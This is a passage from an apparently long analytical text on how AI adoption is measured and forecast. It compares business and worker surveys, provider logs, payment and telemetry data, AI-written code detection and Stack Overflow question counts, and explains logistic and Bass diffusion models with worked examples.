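The mix of firm sizes appears to explain a fairly small share of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% for late 2025 and the Atlanta Fed's 78%, although Allen earlier suggested that it explains a considerable share. For *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) calculated both firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates from the same answers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Weighting by employment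 therefore adds 14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the 60-point gap.

The remaining 46 points must have other causes. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, who may know more about what their companies do but may also want to seem up to date. They may also count small trials that other respondents would ignore. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work, which seems better than treating it as an adoption rate.

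### The Census Bureau's change of question

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A law firm that used a chatbot to draft contracts would presumably answer yes, but one that used a chatbot only to write advertisements might answer no. Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

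In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions". The rate jumped to 17%, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows. Most of the increase came from businesses that had already been using AI for purposes the old question left out.

Joining the series from before and after the wording change would exaggerate growth. The increase from 10% in September 2025 to about 25% in late 2026 is a rise of 150%, but the rise is about 50% when measured from the first results with the new wording.

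Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would make the series continuous for all businesses together, but not for individual industries. Based on Allen's figures, the new wording raised the rate from about 23% to 33% in professional services, a multiplier of about 1.5, and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing, a multiplier of about 2.6. The multiplier probably wouldn't have been constant over time either, since businesses may have started using AI for marketing before production.

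Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that one Census economist opposed changing the survey question because it would end a continuous series and mean starting again from nothing. Ramp supported the change, arguing that AI matters in the back office too. Both positions are reasonable, since the old question was better for tracking growth and the new one is better for measuring how many businesses use AI at all.

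#### How much the wording explains

Before the change, researchers had puzzled over why 35% to 40% of workers used AI when only 5% to 7% of businesses did. Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues conclude in the St. Louis Fed article that the gap was "mostly illusory" and came from the narrow question.

Europe's official survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. About five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. If American firms followed the same pattern, the 7% that used AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34% used it for some purpose.

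The actual rate under the new question was half that. By October 2025, when production use had reached 10%, the same method predicted 45%, which was 28 points too high. The researchers suggest that a list of technologies prompts people to remember uses that a single general question doesn't. That is plausible, because someone may not think of automatic transcription as AI until they see it on a list. But it also means the new wording closed only part of the gap between firms and workers. Weighting by employment closes more of it, and the rest may come from AI use that businesses don't report.

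### Hidden use, exaggeration and missing answers

Workers may use AI without telling their employer, because the company forbids it or they don't want to reveal how quickly they finished their work. Comparing the business and worker surveys gives a rough idea of how much use businesses miss.

In late 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, but only 32% worked at businesses that reported using AI. Even if every employee of those businesses used it, at least 9% of all workers must have been using AI at businesses that said they didn't use it. If only half of those employees used it, the figure would be 25% of all workers, or more than a third of the staff at businesses that reported no AI use. These figures are rough because the business survey, unlike the worker survey, leaves out government employees.

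Bonney and colleagues found some of this use by asking businesses separately about their workers' tasks. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function. Those 23% of firms employed 41% of workers, and in a separate survey of workers, 41% said they used AI. The two surveys would agree only if everyone at those firms used AI. Otherwise, either the people who answered for their companies still missed a lot of use, or workers overstated it.

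Secrecy is only one possible reason. A manager may know that staff use chatbots but not count this as the business using AI. Other managers don't know whether their business uses AI, and 10% to 11% of businesses in the Census survey said so. Even if all of those businesses had used AI, the rate for late 2025 would have been below 30%.

The pressure to hide or exaggerate AI use has probably changed over time. Allen suggests that early on, when companies worried about leaks of confidential data, people had reasons not to admit to using chatbots. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI to raise efficiency. If so, part of the measured growth since 2023 comes from people becoming more willing to report AI use. Nobody has estimated how large that part is.

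The Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses at a time for its survey and gets about 20,000 replies. If 20% of businesses use AI, and 12% of those reply compared with 9.5% of the others, the survey would put adoption at 24%. The Bureau can correct for too many replies from one industry or size of firm because it knows how many such firms exist, but it can't correct for too many from AI users this way because their number is what it is trying to find out.

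### Hours of use

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask people how much they used generative AI in the last week, to measure intensity as well as adoption. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results for all workers.

| | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
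| Work hours saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The percentages of hours are shares of all hours worked, including those of people who never use AI. If AI users work about as many hours as other people, they used AI in 16% of their working hours in 2026 (6.3 ÷ 39.2), or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Assisted hours grew by about half over the period, mostly because more people used AI and only slightly because each user relied on it more.

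Saved hours are harder to measure. Bick and colleagues ask people how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, according to the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Respondents have to estimate this even though they may never have done the task without AI. The 2.2% works out at a little over two hours a week for each user.

The Census household survey had a similar result. Of the people who had used AI in the last week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four and 15% more than four, while 10% said it saved no time and 3% said it lost them time. If those who saved more than four hours saved six on average, the average across all these users was about two hours. The agreement makes it unlikely that either survey drew an unusual sample, but it doesn't show that people judge their savings correctly,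 because both surveys rely on the same kind of guess.

The sources conflict more over hours of use. If, as in the monitoring data that Young cites, 57% of AI users spend under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, the other 43% would have to spend more than a third of theirs for the average to be 16%. That is hard to reconcile with only 2% having made AI a consistent part of their workflow. The two sources probably measure different things. A worker who gets an outline from a chatbot in one minute and spends an hour filling it in may report an hour of assisted work, while the monitoring software records a minute. Some people may also exaggerate their use.

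Bick, Blandin and colleagues also measured which jobs and tasks people use AI for in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They calculated the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. This differs from exposure, which is a judgement of what AI could do. Equitable Growth's summary reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but in only 40% did at least half use it. For more than 40% of individual tasks, at least a fifth of the people who did the task used AI for it, but for fewer than 3% did at least half. The near-disappearance of questions on Stack Overflow is therefore a poor guide to AI use in most other tasks.

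### The Stack Overflow developer survey

Stack Overflow has asked developers about AI every year since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share who used it as 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives 83% for 2026. At first sight, adoption is levelling off because few developers are left to adopt AI.

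The last figure isn't fully comparable with the others. Until 2025, the survey asked people whether they used AI in their "development process". In 2026, it asked them to tick the kinds of AI tools or agents they used in their "role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Ticking items on a list may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget. But a student or hobbyist who uses AI only at home could answer yes to the old question and not to the new one.

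A larger problem, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspected in the 2023 survey, is that an invitation sent mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list misses people who have left the site for chatbots. Suppose 900 of 1,000 developers use AI. If half of the AI users have stopped visiting the site and everyone else still visits, the survey can reach 450 AI users and 100 non-users. It would show 82% adoption instead of the true 90%. The error grows as more AI users leave. If nobody had left in an earlier year when 79% used AI, the survey would show a rise of 3 points instead of the true 11.

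The bias could also go the other way, because AI enthusiasts may be more willing to answer a long list of questions about it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 respondents, 65% fewer than the 89,184 in 2023. A sample of 30,000 is still large enough to make random error tiny, but its size doesn't correct the bias if people who don't respond use AI more or less than those who do.

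The claim on the survey's main page that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day also seems to be wrong. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) shows that, among daily users, 31% used AI for four hours or more, 24% for two to four and 26% for one to two. These figures add up to about 80% of daily users, not of all respondents. The same article reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. If that holds for AI users in general, about 61% of respondents were daily users, and only about half of respondents used AI for an hour or more a day.

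### Records of AI itself

Usage records don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But each kind of record covers only part of AI use, and the organisation that holds the data usually decides what to publish.

| Record | What it counts | What it misses | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Conversations with one company's AI, or accounts that use it | Other companies' AI, and sometimes business customers | OpenAI, Anthropic |
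| Payments | Businesses that pay for AI | Free tools, AI bundled with other software, employees' own subscriptions | Ramp |
| Company telemetry | Employees' use of particular tools | Other tools and other companies | Employers and software sellers |
| Public code | Code that looks AI-written or carries an AI tool's name | Private code, and AI-written code that nobody can recognise | Mostly academic researchers |

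#### Provider logs

The companies that run chatbots have the most detailed records, but they mostly publish summaries. Anthropic's Economic Index, the data that Agarwal and colleagues used, gives the percentage of conversations with Claude that relate to each work task. It counts conversations, so a person who starts 50 short chats has 50 times the weight of someone who does the same work in one long chat. As with a Google Trends index, a task's percentage can fall even while people are using Claude for it more.

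Agarwal and colleagues call their measure AI usage and find that creative, complex tasks with little routine score highest on it. A task can have a large share of conversations because most people who do it use Claude, or because many people do it and a small share of them use Claude. Provider logs can't distinguish these cases because the provider doesn't know how many people do the task without its product. The task measure from Bick and colleagues distinguishes them by dividing by the number of people who do the task.

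Adding up several providers' users wouldn't give total adoption either, because some users would be counted more than once. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), written by a consultant, cites a January 2026 survey of executives at 100 very large companies, 81% of which used models from at least three families. Each company in that 81% would appear in several providers' counts, as would a person who uses ChatGPT at home and Claude at work.

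#### Payments

Ramp's AI Index uses card and bill payments by more than 70,000 American firms to estimate the share of businesses that pay for AI. A payment is good evidence that someone at the company at least meant to use AI. The index also catches purchases that employees make on company cards without their managers' knowledge. Costa describes a company whose $120,000 of annual AI spending appeared on no provider's dashboard because employees had bought all of it this way.

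But a payment is a poor measure of how many people use AI or how much they use it. A company of 500 counts as a payer whether one employee has a $20 subscription or the company buys 500 subscriptions that nobody opens. As in Stevens's study of freelance spending, AI bundled with Microsoft's or Google's other products is missing from the data. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of American businesses, and a company that chose a newer spending-management service may also be quicker to try AI.

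Another problem with surveys of business spending is that investors in AI companies run some of them. Costa points out that two of the most cited come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Each survey favours the company that its publisher has invested in. Menlo found that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz found that 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic. Because one survey measured spending and the other measured usage, both could be right if Anthropic had fewer customers who spent more.

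#### Company telemetry

An employer can see who uses a tool and who could have used it but didn't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses both kinds of data on tens of thousands of Microsoft's software engineers to study the first months of Copilot CLI, a coding agent that engineers control by typing commands.

The researchers counted engineers as having tried the new tool when they first opened it, and as having kept it if they used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Engineers who had used an older version of Copilot on more than 60 days in the previous quarter had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used the older version, but 12% to 15% lower odds of keeping it. A survey that asked only whether engineers had ever used the new tool would have been misleading about who relied on it.

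The strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried the tool was its use by others under the same senior manager. If more than a quarter of them had recently used it, the engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than if none had. For example, a 2% chance would instead be about 6%. This may be because colleagues recommended it, but people under the same manager also do similar work and may get the same instructions.

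Telemetry can mislead when a company changes which AI tools its employees can use. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose access to Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues stopped their analysis before then, because engineers who had to switch from Claude Code would have looked like new adopters in data on Copilot use alone. Microsoft also sells Copilot, so it has an interest in the results.

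Dashboard labels can overstate how much people use a tool. Young describes a Microsoft method that classes people as habitual Copilot users if they used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks, so nine actions in that time could be enough. The "power user" label also requires an average of at least 15 actions a week.

#### AI-written code in public repositories

Programmers publish a great deal of code on sites such as GitHub, with a dated record of every change. Daniotti and colleagues, as described by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, trained a classifier to recognise AI-assisted code and used it to trace the spread of AI across countries. Other researchers look for labels left by AI tools, such as the line Claude Code normally adds to name itself as co-author of a change. Yang used those lines to identify Claude Code users among 16,000 scientists.

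A classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of code it flags isn't the share that AI wrote. If analysts know how often it makes each mistake, they can correct for them:

**AI-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of AI-written code and wrongly flags 5% of human code. If AI wrote 30% of the code, the classifier flags 27.5% of it (24% correctly and 3.5% wrongly). The formula converts that 27.5% back to 30%. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate from code published before AI tools existed, because people wrote all of it.

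The detection rate is harder to keep up to date, because new models write differently from the ones the classifier learned from. If AI's share rose to 40% but the detection rate fell to 60%, the classifier would flag 27% of the code. An analyst who still assumed a detection rate of 80% would conclude that AI's share had fallen to 29%.

Labels avoid this problem but miss anyone who turns them off or copies code from a chatbot window. Both methods leave out private code, which includes most of what companies write. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a programmer with no detectable AI use may still be using AI. But anyone can download the public code and check the result, which isn't possible with OpenAI's conversations or Ramp's payments.

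### What traces add to surveys and records

None of these sources gives good evidence of what people would have done without AI. A log may show that a programmer pasted an error message into ChatGPT, but not what she would otherwise have done. In the Census household survey, searching for information or technical help was the most common use of AI at work, reported by 37% of workers. That figure includes both searches that replaced a visit to a website and those that people wouldn't otherwise have made.

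Gallup asked people about this directly. Kemp reports that frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in how much they collaborated. This supports the idea that chatbots replace searches more than conversations with colleagues. But people can't easily recall a small change in something they rarely did. A programmer who used to post one question a year won't notice that she has stopped, but if 100,000 programmers like her stop, the drop will show in the site's total.

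People also use AI alongside older methods. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents searched online for answers and 70% asked AI, so at least 53% did both. The 70% adoption rate therefore doesn't show how far searching has declined, which can only be learned by measuring searches directly.

Traces also don't depend on which AI tool people used or whether they admitted using it. If an employee secretly uses a chatbot on her phone, her company's telemetry won't record it, and the company may not report it to the Census Bureau. But if she would otherwise have hired a freelancer or posted a question, the count of jobs or questions will still be lower.

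Traces are much worse for finding out who uses AI and how much. The Census household survey found that, among people who had used AI at work, 30% of men and 17% of women had done so every day of the previous week. A count of missing questions could not show this difference, or heavier use by people who have already stopped posting.

Activity data and a survey can together show how far AI users cut back, which neither can show alone. By late April 2023, posts on Stack Overflow were about 25% lower than del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated they would have been without ChatGPT. In the developer survey that May, 44% of respondents used AI. If AI users would otherwise have posted as often as everyone else, they must have cut their posting by about 57% (0.25 ÷ 0.44), far more than the 2.7% difference in weekly posting that the researchers found among survey respondents. But if the survey missed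 many of the AI users who had left the site, and 60% of developers were using AI, the average cut would be about 42%.

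## Models of how technologies spread

Surveys, usage records and substitution traces measure AI use up to the present. To estimate how many people will use AI later, analysts often use a *diffusion model*, an equation for how the share of people who have adopted a technology grows over time. Most produce an S-shaped curve. Adoption grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its *ceiling*, the share at which it levels off.

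### Hybrid corn

In the 1930s, American farmers began large-scale planting of hybrid corn, which is grown from seed produced by crossing different strains. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in different states and districts. This reduced each area's history to three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it grew and where it levelled off.

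*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) argues that profit explained much of the variation in when farmers began planting hybrid corn, how fast they switched and how many eventually did. Hybrids yielded 15–20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added the most bushels per acre where land was already productive, and farmers there switched fastest. Seed companies also served the largest markets first. Many southern farmers started late because good hybrids for their region didn't exist until the mid-1940s.

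By 1959 hybrid corn covered close to 100% of corn land in most of the Corn Belt. In western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption had levelled off at 30–60%, because yields were low and unpredictable and the seed didn't pay on poorer land.

Almost no farmer planted hybrid seed on all their corn land the first time they tried it. The share of farmers who had adopted it was therefore much higher than the share of land it covered, just as the share of workers who use AI is much higher than the share of work they do with it. Griliches warned that adoption ceilings aren't constant, since better hybrids would raise them.

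### The logistic curve

Griliches used the *logistic* curve, the simplest S-shaped one:

**A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))**

A(t) is the share of people who have adopted by time *t*, and K is the ceiling on that share. t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling, r is the speed of adoption, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling if r is 1 per year, and eight years if r is 0.5 per year.

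The same curve can be written as a rate of growth:

**growth in adoption per year = r × A × (1 − A/K)**

On the usual interpretation, people adopt a technology because they see others using it. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. The equation also assumes that nobody stops using the technology.

Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve even if people don't copy each other. Everyone could decide independently while the price gradually falls, so that people with less to gain adopt later. The logistic curve doesn't include prices or quality. Griliches later acknowledged that it treats time as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises over the years for reasons outside the equation.

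### The Bass model

A logistic curve needs some adopters to start with. Bass (1969) added people who adopt without being influenced by earlier buyers, and tested the model on sales of eleven consumer durables. Its equation is:

**dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)**

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so adoption in the whole population is K × F. The left-hand side, dF/dt, is how fast F is growing. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. The last bracket is the share of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted.

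If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both models to home solar installations from June 2016 onwards. The estimate of p was consistent with zero, so they described the data equally well.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.5 for q. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, sales would peak about nine years after launch, and only 0.6% of eventual buyers would have bought the product within six months.

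In the developer survey, 44% of respondents used AI tools about six months after ChatGPT's release. Some had already used earlier coding assistants. But if all of these users had started after the release, p would have to be about 1, a hundred times larger than in the example. A free website that is in the news every day spreads very differently from the colour televisions whose sales Bass forecast. Typical values from past products are therefore a poor starting point for a model of chatbot use.

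### Why early data can't show the ceiling

In the developer survey, 44% of respondents used AI in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Suppose an analyst in 2024 wanted to forecast the next two years with a logistic curve.

In 2023, assuming a ceiling of 100%, there were 44 users for every 56 people who might still adopt, a ratio of 0.79. In 2024 there were 62 for every 38, a ratio of 1.63. On a logistic curve this ratio grows by the same factor each year, here 2.08, so in 2025 it would be 3.39, or 77% adoption.

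With a ceiling of 70%, 26 out of every 100 people were left to adopt in 2023 and 8 in 2024. The ratio of adopters to people left to adopt rose from 1.69 to 7.75, a factor of 4.6. If it rose by the same factor for another year, adoption would reach 68%, just below the ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Speed (r) | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.52 | 68% | 70% |
| 80% | 1.04 | 73% | 77% |
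| 90% | 0.84 | 75% | 83% |
| 100% | 0.73 | 77% | 88% |
| *Survey result* | | *79%* | *83%* |

All four curves pass exactly through the results for 2023 and 2024, so the analyst can't use those results to choose between them. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the speed and the midpoint), and two data points can determine only two. The assumed ceiling also changes the estimated speed. Adoption would take 5.5 years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling if the ceiling is 100%, but 2.6 years if it is 70%.

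The 2025 result, 79%, was higher than any of these forecasts. A straight line would have been closer, because adding another 18 points to 62% gives 80%. But the same line predicts 98% for 2026, when the survey found 83%.

Three data points are enough to calculate the ceiling, but the result can be useless. The logistic curve through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 results levels off at 114%, which is impossible, and the one through the 2024, 2025 and 2026 results levels off at 84%. The survey changed its question in 2026. If the old question would have given 86% that year instead of 83%, the estimated ceiling would be 89%. The survey also under-represents developers who have left Stack Overflow.

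The problem is worse earlier in a technology's spread. The ceiling appears in the growth equation only in the term (1 − A/K), which is close to 1 when adoption is low. With adoption at 5% and r at 0.7, adoption grows at 3.2 points a year if the ceiling is 50% and 3.3 points if it is 100%, a difference too small for any ordinary survey to detect.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to early data missed later quarterly numbers of adopters by 47% on average, because adoption hadn't yet started to follow an S-curve. A model of how individual households weigh the costs and benefits of solar panels, now and in the future, missed by 16%.

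An analyst can partly estimate the ceiling on adoption from evidence other than adoption data, as Griliches did by asking where hybrid seed would be profitable. For AI, that would mean estimating how many people have work it can do at a worthwhile price. Such an estimate is also uncertain, but it at least bears directly on the ceiling.

### From first use to intensive use

Technologies have often taken decades to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. These delays cover only the time until a country began using a technology, and widespread use took longer.

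Electricity is the best-known case. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) points out that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Early on, many factories replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

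Computers and later digital technologies spread faster. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) compared the use of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing at work. Each reached 40–50% of workers by the end of its first decade on the mass market, and growth then slowed sharply.

Generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 45% of workers used it for their job in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic, which sells AI, also concluded in September 2025 that AI was following the same pattern as twentieth-century technologies, but faster.

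This comparison is inexact because Arnon measured each technology differently. The figure for computers is the share of workers who used one, while the figure for cloud computing includes every employee of a company that used it. For smartphones, Arnon treats an entire industry as having adopted them once 2% of its job advertisements mention them. The comparison also depends on the start dates. Arnon counts computer adoption from the IBM PC in 1981, although people could buy personal computers before then.

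A fast start also doesn't mean that intensive use will follow quickly. In the same survey, workers used AI in only 6.3% of all working hours. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of company ChatGPT accounts, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", because firms still have to learn where AI fits into their work. Adoption reached 45% of workers in three and a half years, but that pace may be a poor guide to how long the learning will take.

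### How AI strains the models

The standard models describe people deciding once whether to adopt a product that stays much the same. AI differs from this in several ways.

#### The product keeps improving

As AI improves, it can do more jobs for more people, so the adoption ceiling rises while the analyst is trying to estimate it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the resulting error "low ceiling bias" and proposes adding together three logistic curves, one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for more autonomous systems.

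Three curves are more realistic than one, but they are harder to estimate. They have nine unknowns instead of three, and nobody has data on a wave of technology that has hardly begun. The three ceilings also add up to a fixed total of 10 on the index's scale, so someone still has to decide in advance where the growth will end.

A new kind of product can spread quickly even when overall AI adoption is nearly flat. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share of respondents who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, and the share who used agents at all rose from 31% to 59%. The April survey was smaller, so its respondents may have differed, but these increases are far larger than the rise from 79% to 83% in the use of any AI tool.

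#### People use AI more after adopting it

The Bass model counts each buyer once, at the first purchase. That is reasonable for a refrigerator but not for a chatbot, which someone might use once a month at first and all day two years later. Early and later adopters may also use it for different things. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that early adopters favoured valuable specialised uses such as coding, while later ones also asked about sports, products and home maintenance. The average conversation may therefore become less economically valuable as AI spreads, even if every existing user relies on it more.

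AI use can also fall. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) followed 1,200 employees of a large company for 18 months after it introduced an AI tool for analysing documents. The number of weekly users dipped, then grew again as the company built the tool into existing workflows and later let it carry out tasks. Logistic and Bass curves can't fall, so they fitted the data badly, with typical errors more than four times those of a model that combined fading novelty with growing usefulness. However, that model was designed to produce such a dip, and its close fit to past data doesn't show that it would have forecast the dip.

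#### AI arrives inside other software

Google added AI Overviews above its search results, so most people got them without deciding to adopt them. If an office program with 10 million users adds an AI assistant, the number of people with access jumps by 10 million overnight, even if few of them wanted it. Neither imitation nor individual initiative explains that jump, and fitting a curve to it would greatly overestimate the speed of adoption.

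The opposite error is also possible, because if the assistant works invisibly, people may use it every day without telling a survey that they use AI. Analysts can partly avoid both problems by counting people who use a feature regularly, but they need the software company's records to do so.

### Forecasts of AI adoption

Formal diffusion models of AI are rare, according to *Toward a new AI winter* (2026). Several of the models it lists cover a narrow setting, such as one university or one financial company. The broader forecasts from 2025 and 2026 use very different data and assumptions.

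Arnon's forecast combines the adoption curves of the four earlier technologies into one and extends it to 35 years after a product's launch. On this curve, AI becomes almost fully part of production by about 2040, with small gains afterwards. Full adoption here means that AI does all the work it can profitably do, not that all workers use it, so the 45% adoption rate in 2026 isn't a direct test of the forecast. The rate does suggest that early adoption is faster for AI than it was for those four technologies.

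*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses logistic curves for the spread of AI agents across American regions. It doesn't estimate their speed from a single set of data on agents, but sets r at 0.85 and compares this with other measures of AI adoption:

| Measure | Speed (r) | Years from 12% to 88% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents (assumed) | 0.85 | 5 |
| Companies using any AI, McKinsey survey, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 16 |
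| Share of US job advertisements mentioning AI, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 31 |

The sixfold range shows how much the result depends on what an analyst counts. The McKinsey series has only nine annual figures, and they don't form a clean S-curve. The curve for job advertisements doesn't reach its midpoint until 2030, so its ceiling is largely a guess.

The assumed midpoints for agents run from April 2024 in the San Francisco Bay Area to October 2025 in the slowest regions. The ceiling doesn't affect percentage growth, so we can compare these curves with Stack Overflow's figures without knowing it. Between mid-2025 and April 2026, the curve for San Francisco grows by about 15% and the slowest one by about 40%. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used agents grew by 90%. Those respondents were developers from around the world, not workers in American cities, but their faster growth in agent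 use suggests that the assumed midpoints are too early.

Anthropic has forecast how evenly AI use will spread but not how much it will grow. In January, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude use per person would be equal across American states in two to five years if the trend continued. The estimate in the March report was five to nine years, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

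The forecast changed so much because the trend slowed. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every state has the same use per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.31 and then only to 0.29. Across countries, use became more concentrated over the same period. Three more months of data roughly doubled the predicted time, which is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from a few early observations.

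The market researcher EMARKETER expects growth in generative AI use to slow soon. Its *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* puts monthly users in the United States at 152.9 million in 2026, or 45% of the population, and forecasts 164.9 million in 2027 and 189.3 million in 2030. The 2030 figure would be about 55% of the population if the population hardly changes.

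The 2027 figure will provide an early test, but only of the number of users, not of how much they use AI.

### Using a substitution trace in a diffusion model

A trace can provide frequent data on timing, which an annual survey lacks. As with searches, the proportional fall in an activity equals the adoption rate multiplied by adopters' average proportional cut. This assumes that nothing else affects the activity and that adopters would otherwise have done as much of it as everyone else.

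Suppose adoption follows a logistic curve with an 80% ceiling and each adopter posts 60% fewer questions. The fall in questions then follows a logistic curve that levels off at 48%. It reaches half of that, 24%, in the same week that adoption reaches 40%. The two curves have different ceilings but the same speed and midpoint, so an analyst could estimate the timing from weekly question counts and the ceiling from surveys.

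The annual developer survey provided only one figure in 2023, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could see the gap between Stack Overflow and its comparison sites begin to widen about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The number of questions also dropped sharply the month after GPT-4 came out. A smooth adoption curve doesn't allow for such a sudden change, so a trace like the question count can show an analyst when a better product may have changed the path of adoption.

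The average amount by which adopters cut their questions changes over time. If adoption stays at 60% while the average cut rises from 40% to 80%, the fall in total questions doubles from 24% to 48%. An analyst who assumed a constant cut would conclude that the number of adopters had doubled.

Treating the fall in activity as the adoption rate is a bigger mistake. The table compares the fall in Stack Overflow questions since November 2022 with developer surveys taken before and after each date. The December 2023 figure is an estimate based on the later decline.

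| Month | Fall in questions | AI use in the previous survey | AI use in the next survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | about 61% | 44% | 62% |
| December 2024 | 84% | 62% | 79% |
| December 2025 | 96% | 79% | 83% |

In December 2023 the fall was within the range of the two surveys. A year later it exceeded both surveys' figures, and by December 2025 it was 13 points above even the following year's adoption rate.

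If 83% of developers used AI, and they had previously asked 83% of the questions, the count would have fallen by only 83% even if they had all stopped posting. AI users alone could explain a 96% fall only if they had asked at least 96% of the questions. Otherwise, people who didn't use AI must also have asked fewer questions, or the survey must have missed many AI users. The older decline and the departure of volunteers who answered questions would both reduce posting by people who had never used a chatbot.

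These other causes distort the estimated speed of adoption as well as its level. A logistic curve through the three falls in the table has an r of 1.1, compared with 0.73 for a curve through the first two developer surveys with a 100% ceiling. An analyst who used the question count only for timing would therefore still conclude that AI spread about 50% faster than the surveys suggest. The early months are a safer source of timing than the raw count over three years because researchers have estimated a counterfactual for them.

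To use a longer trace, an analyst would need to measure repeatedly how much adopters cut their activity on average. The browsing panels' two estimates of this cut for web searches, 22% and 39%, are too imprecise to show a real increase. But if the average cut did rise from 22% to 39%, total searches lost to AI would have grown by 77% even with no new adopters.

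## Turning the measures into forecasts of economic impact

An adoption curve forecasts how many people will use AI. To turn that into a forecast of how much more the economy will produce, economists estimate how much of the economy's work AI could affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much each use saves.

### The task-based calculation

Suppose a task accounts for 2% of everything the economy spends on production, and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Adding up such savings over all tasks gives:

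**productivity gain ≈ share of costs in affected tasks × share of those tasks in which AI is used × average cost saving**

Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. The formula gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity, so if that rise is spread over ten years, it adds about a tenth of the total to productivity growth each year.

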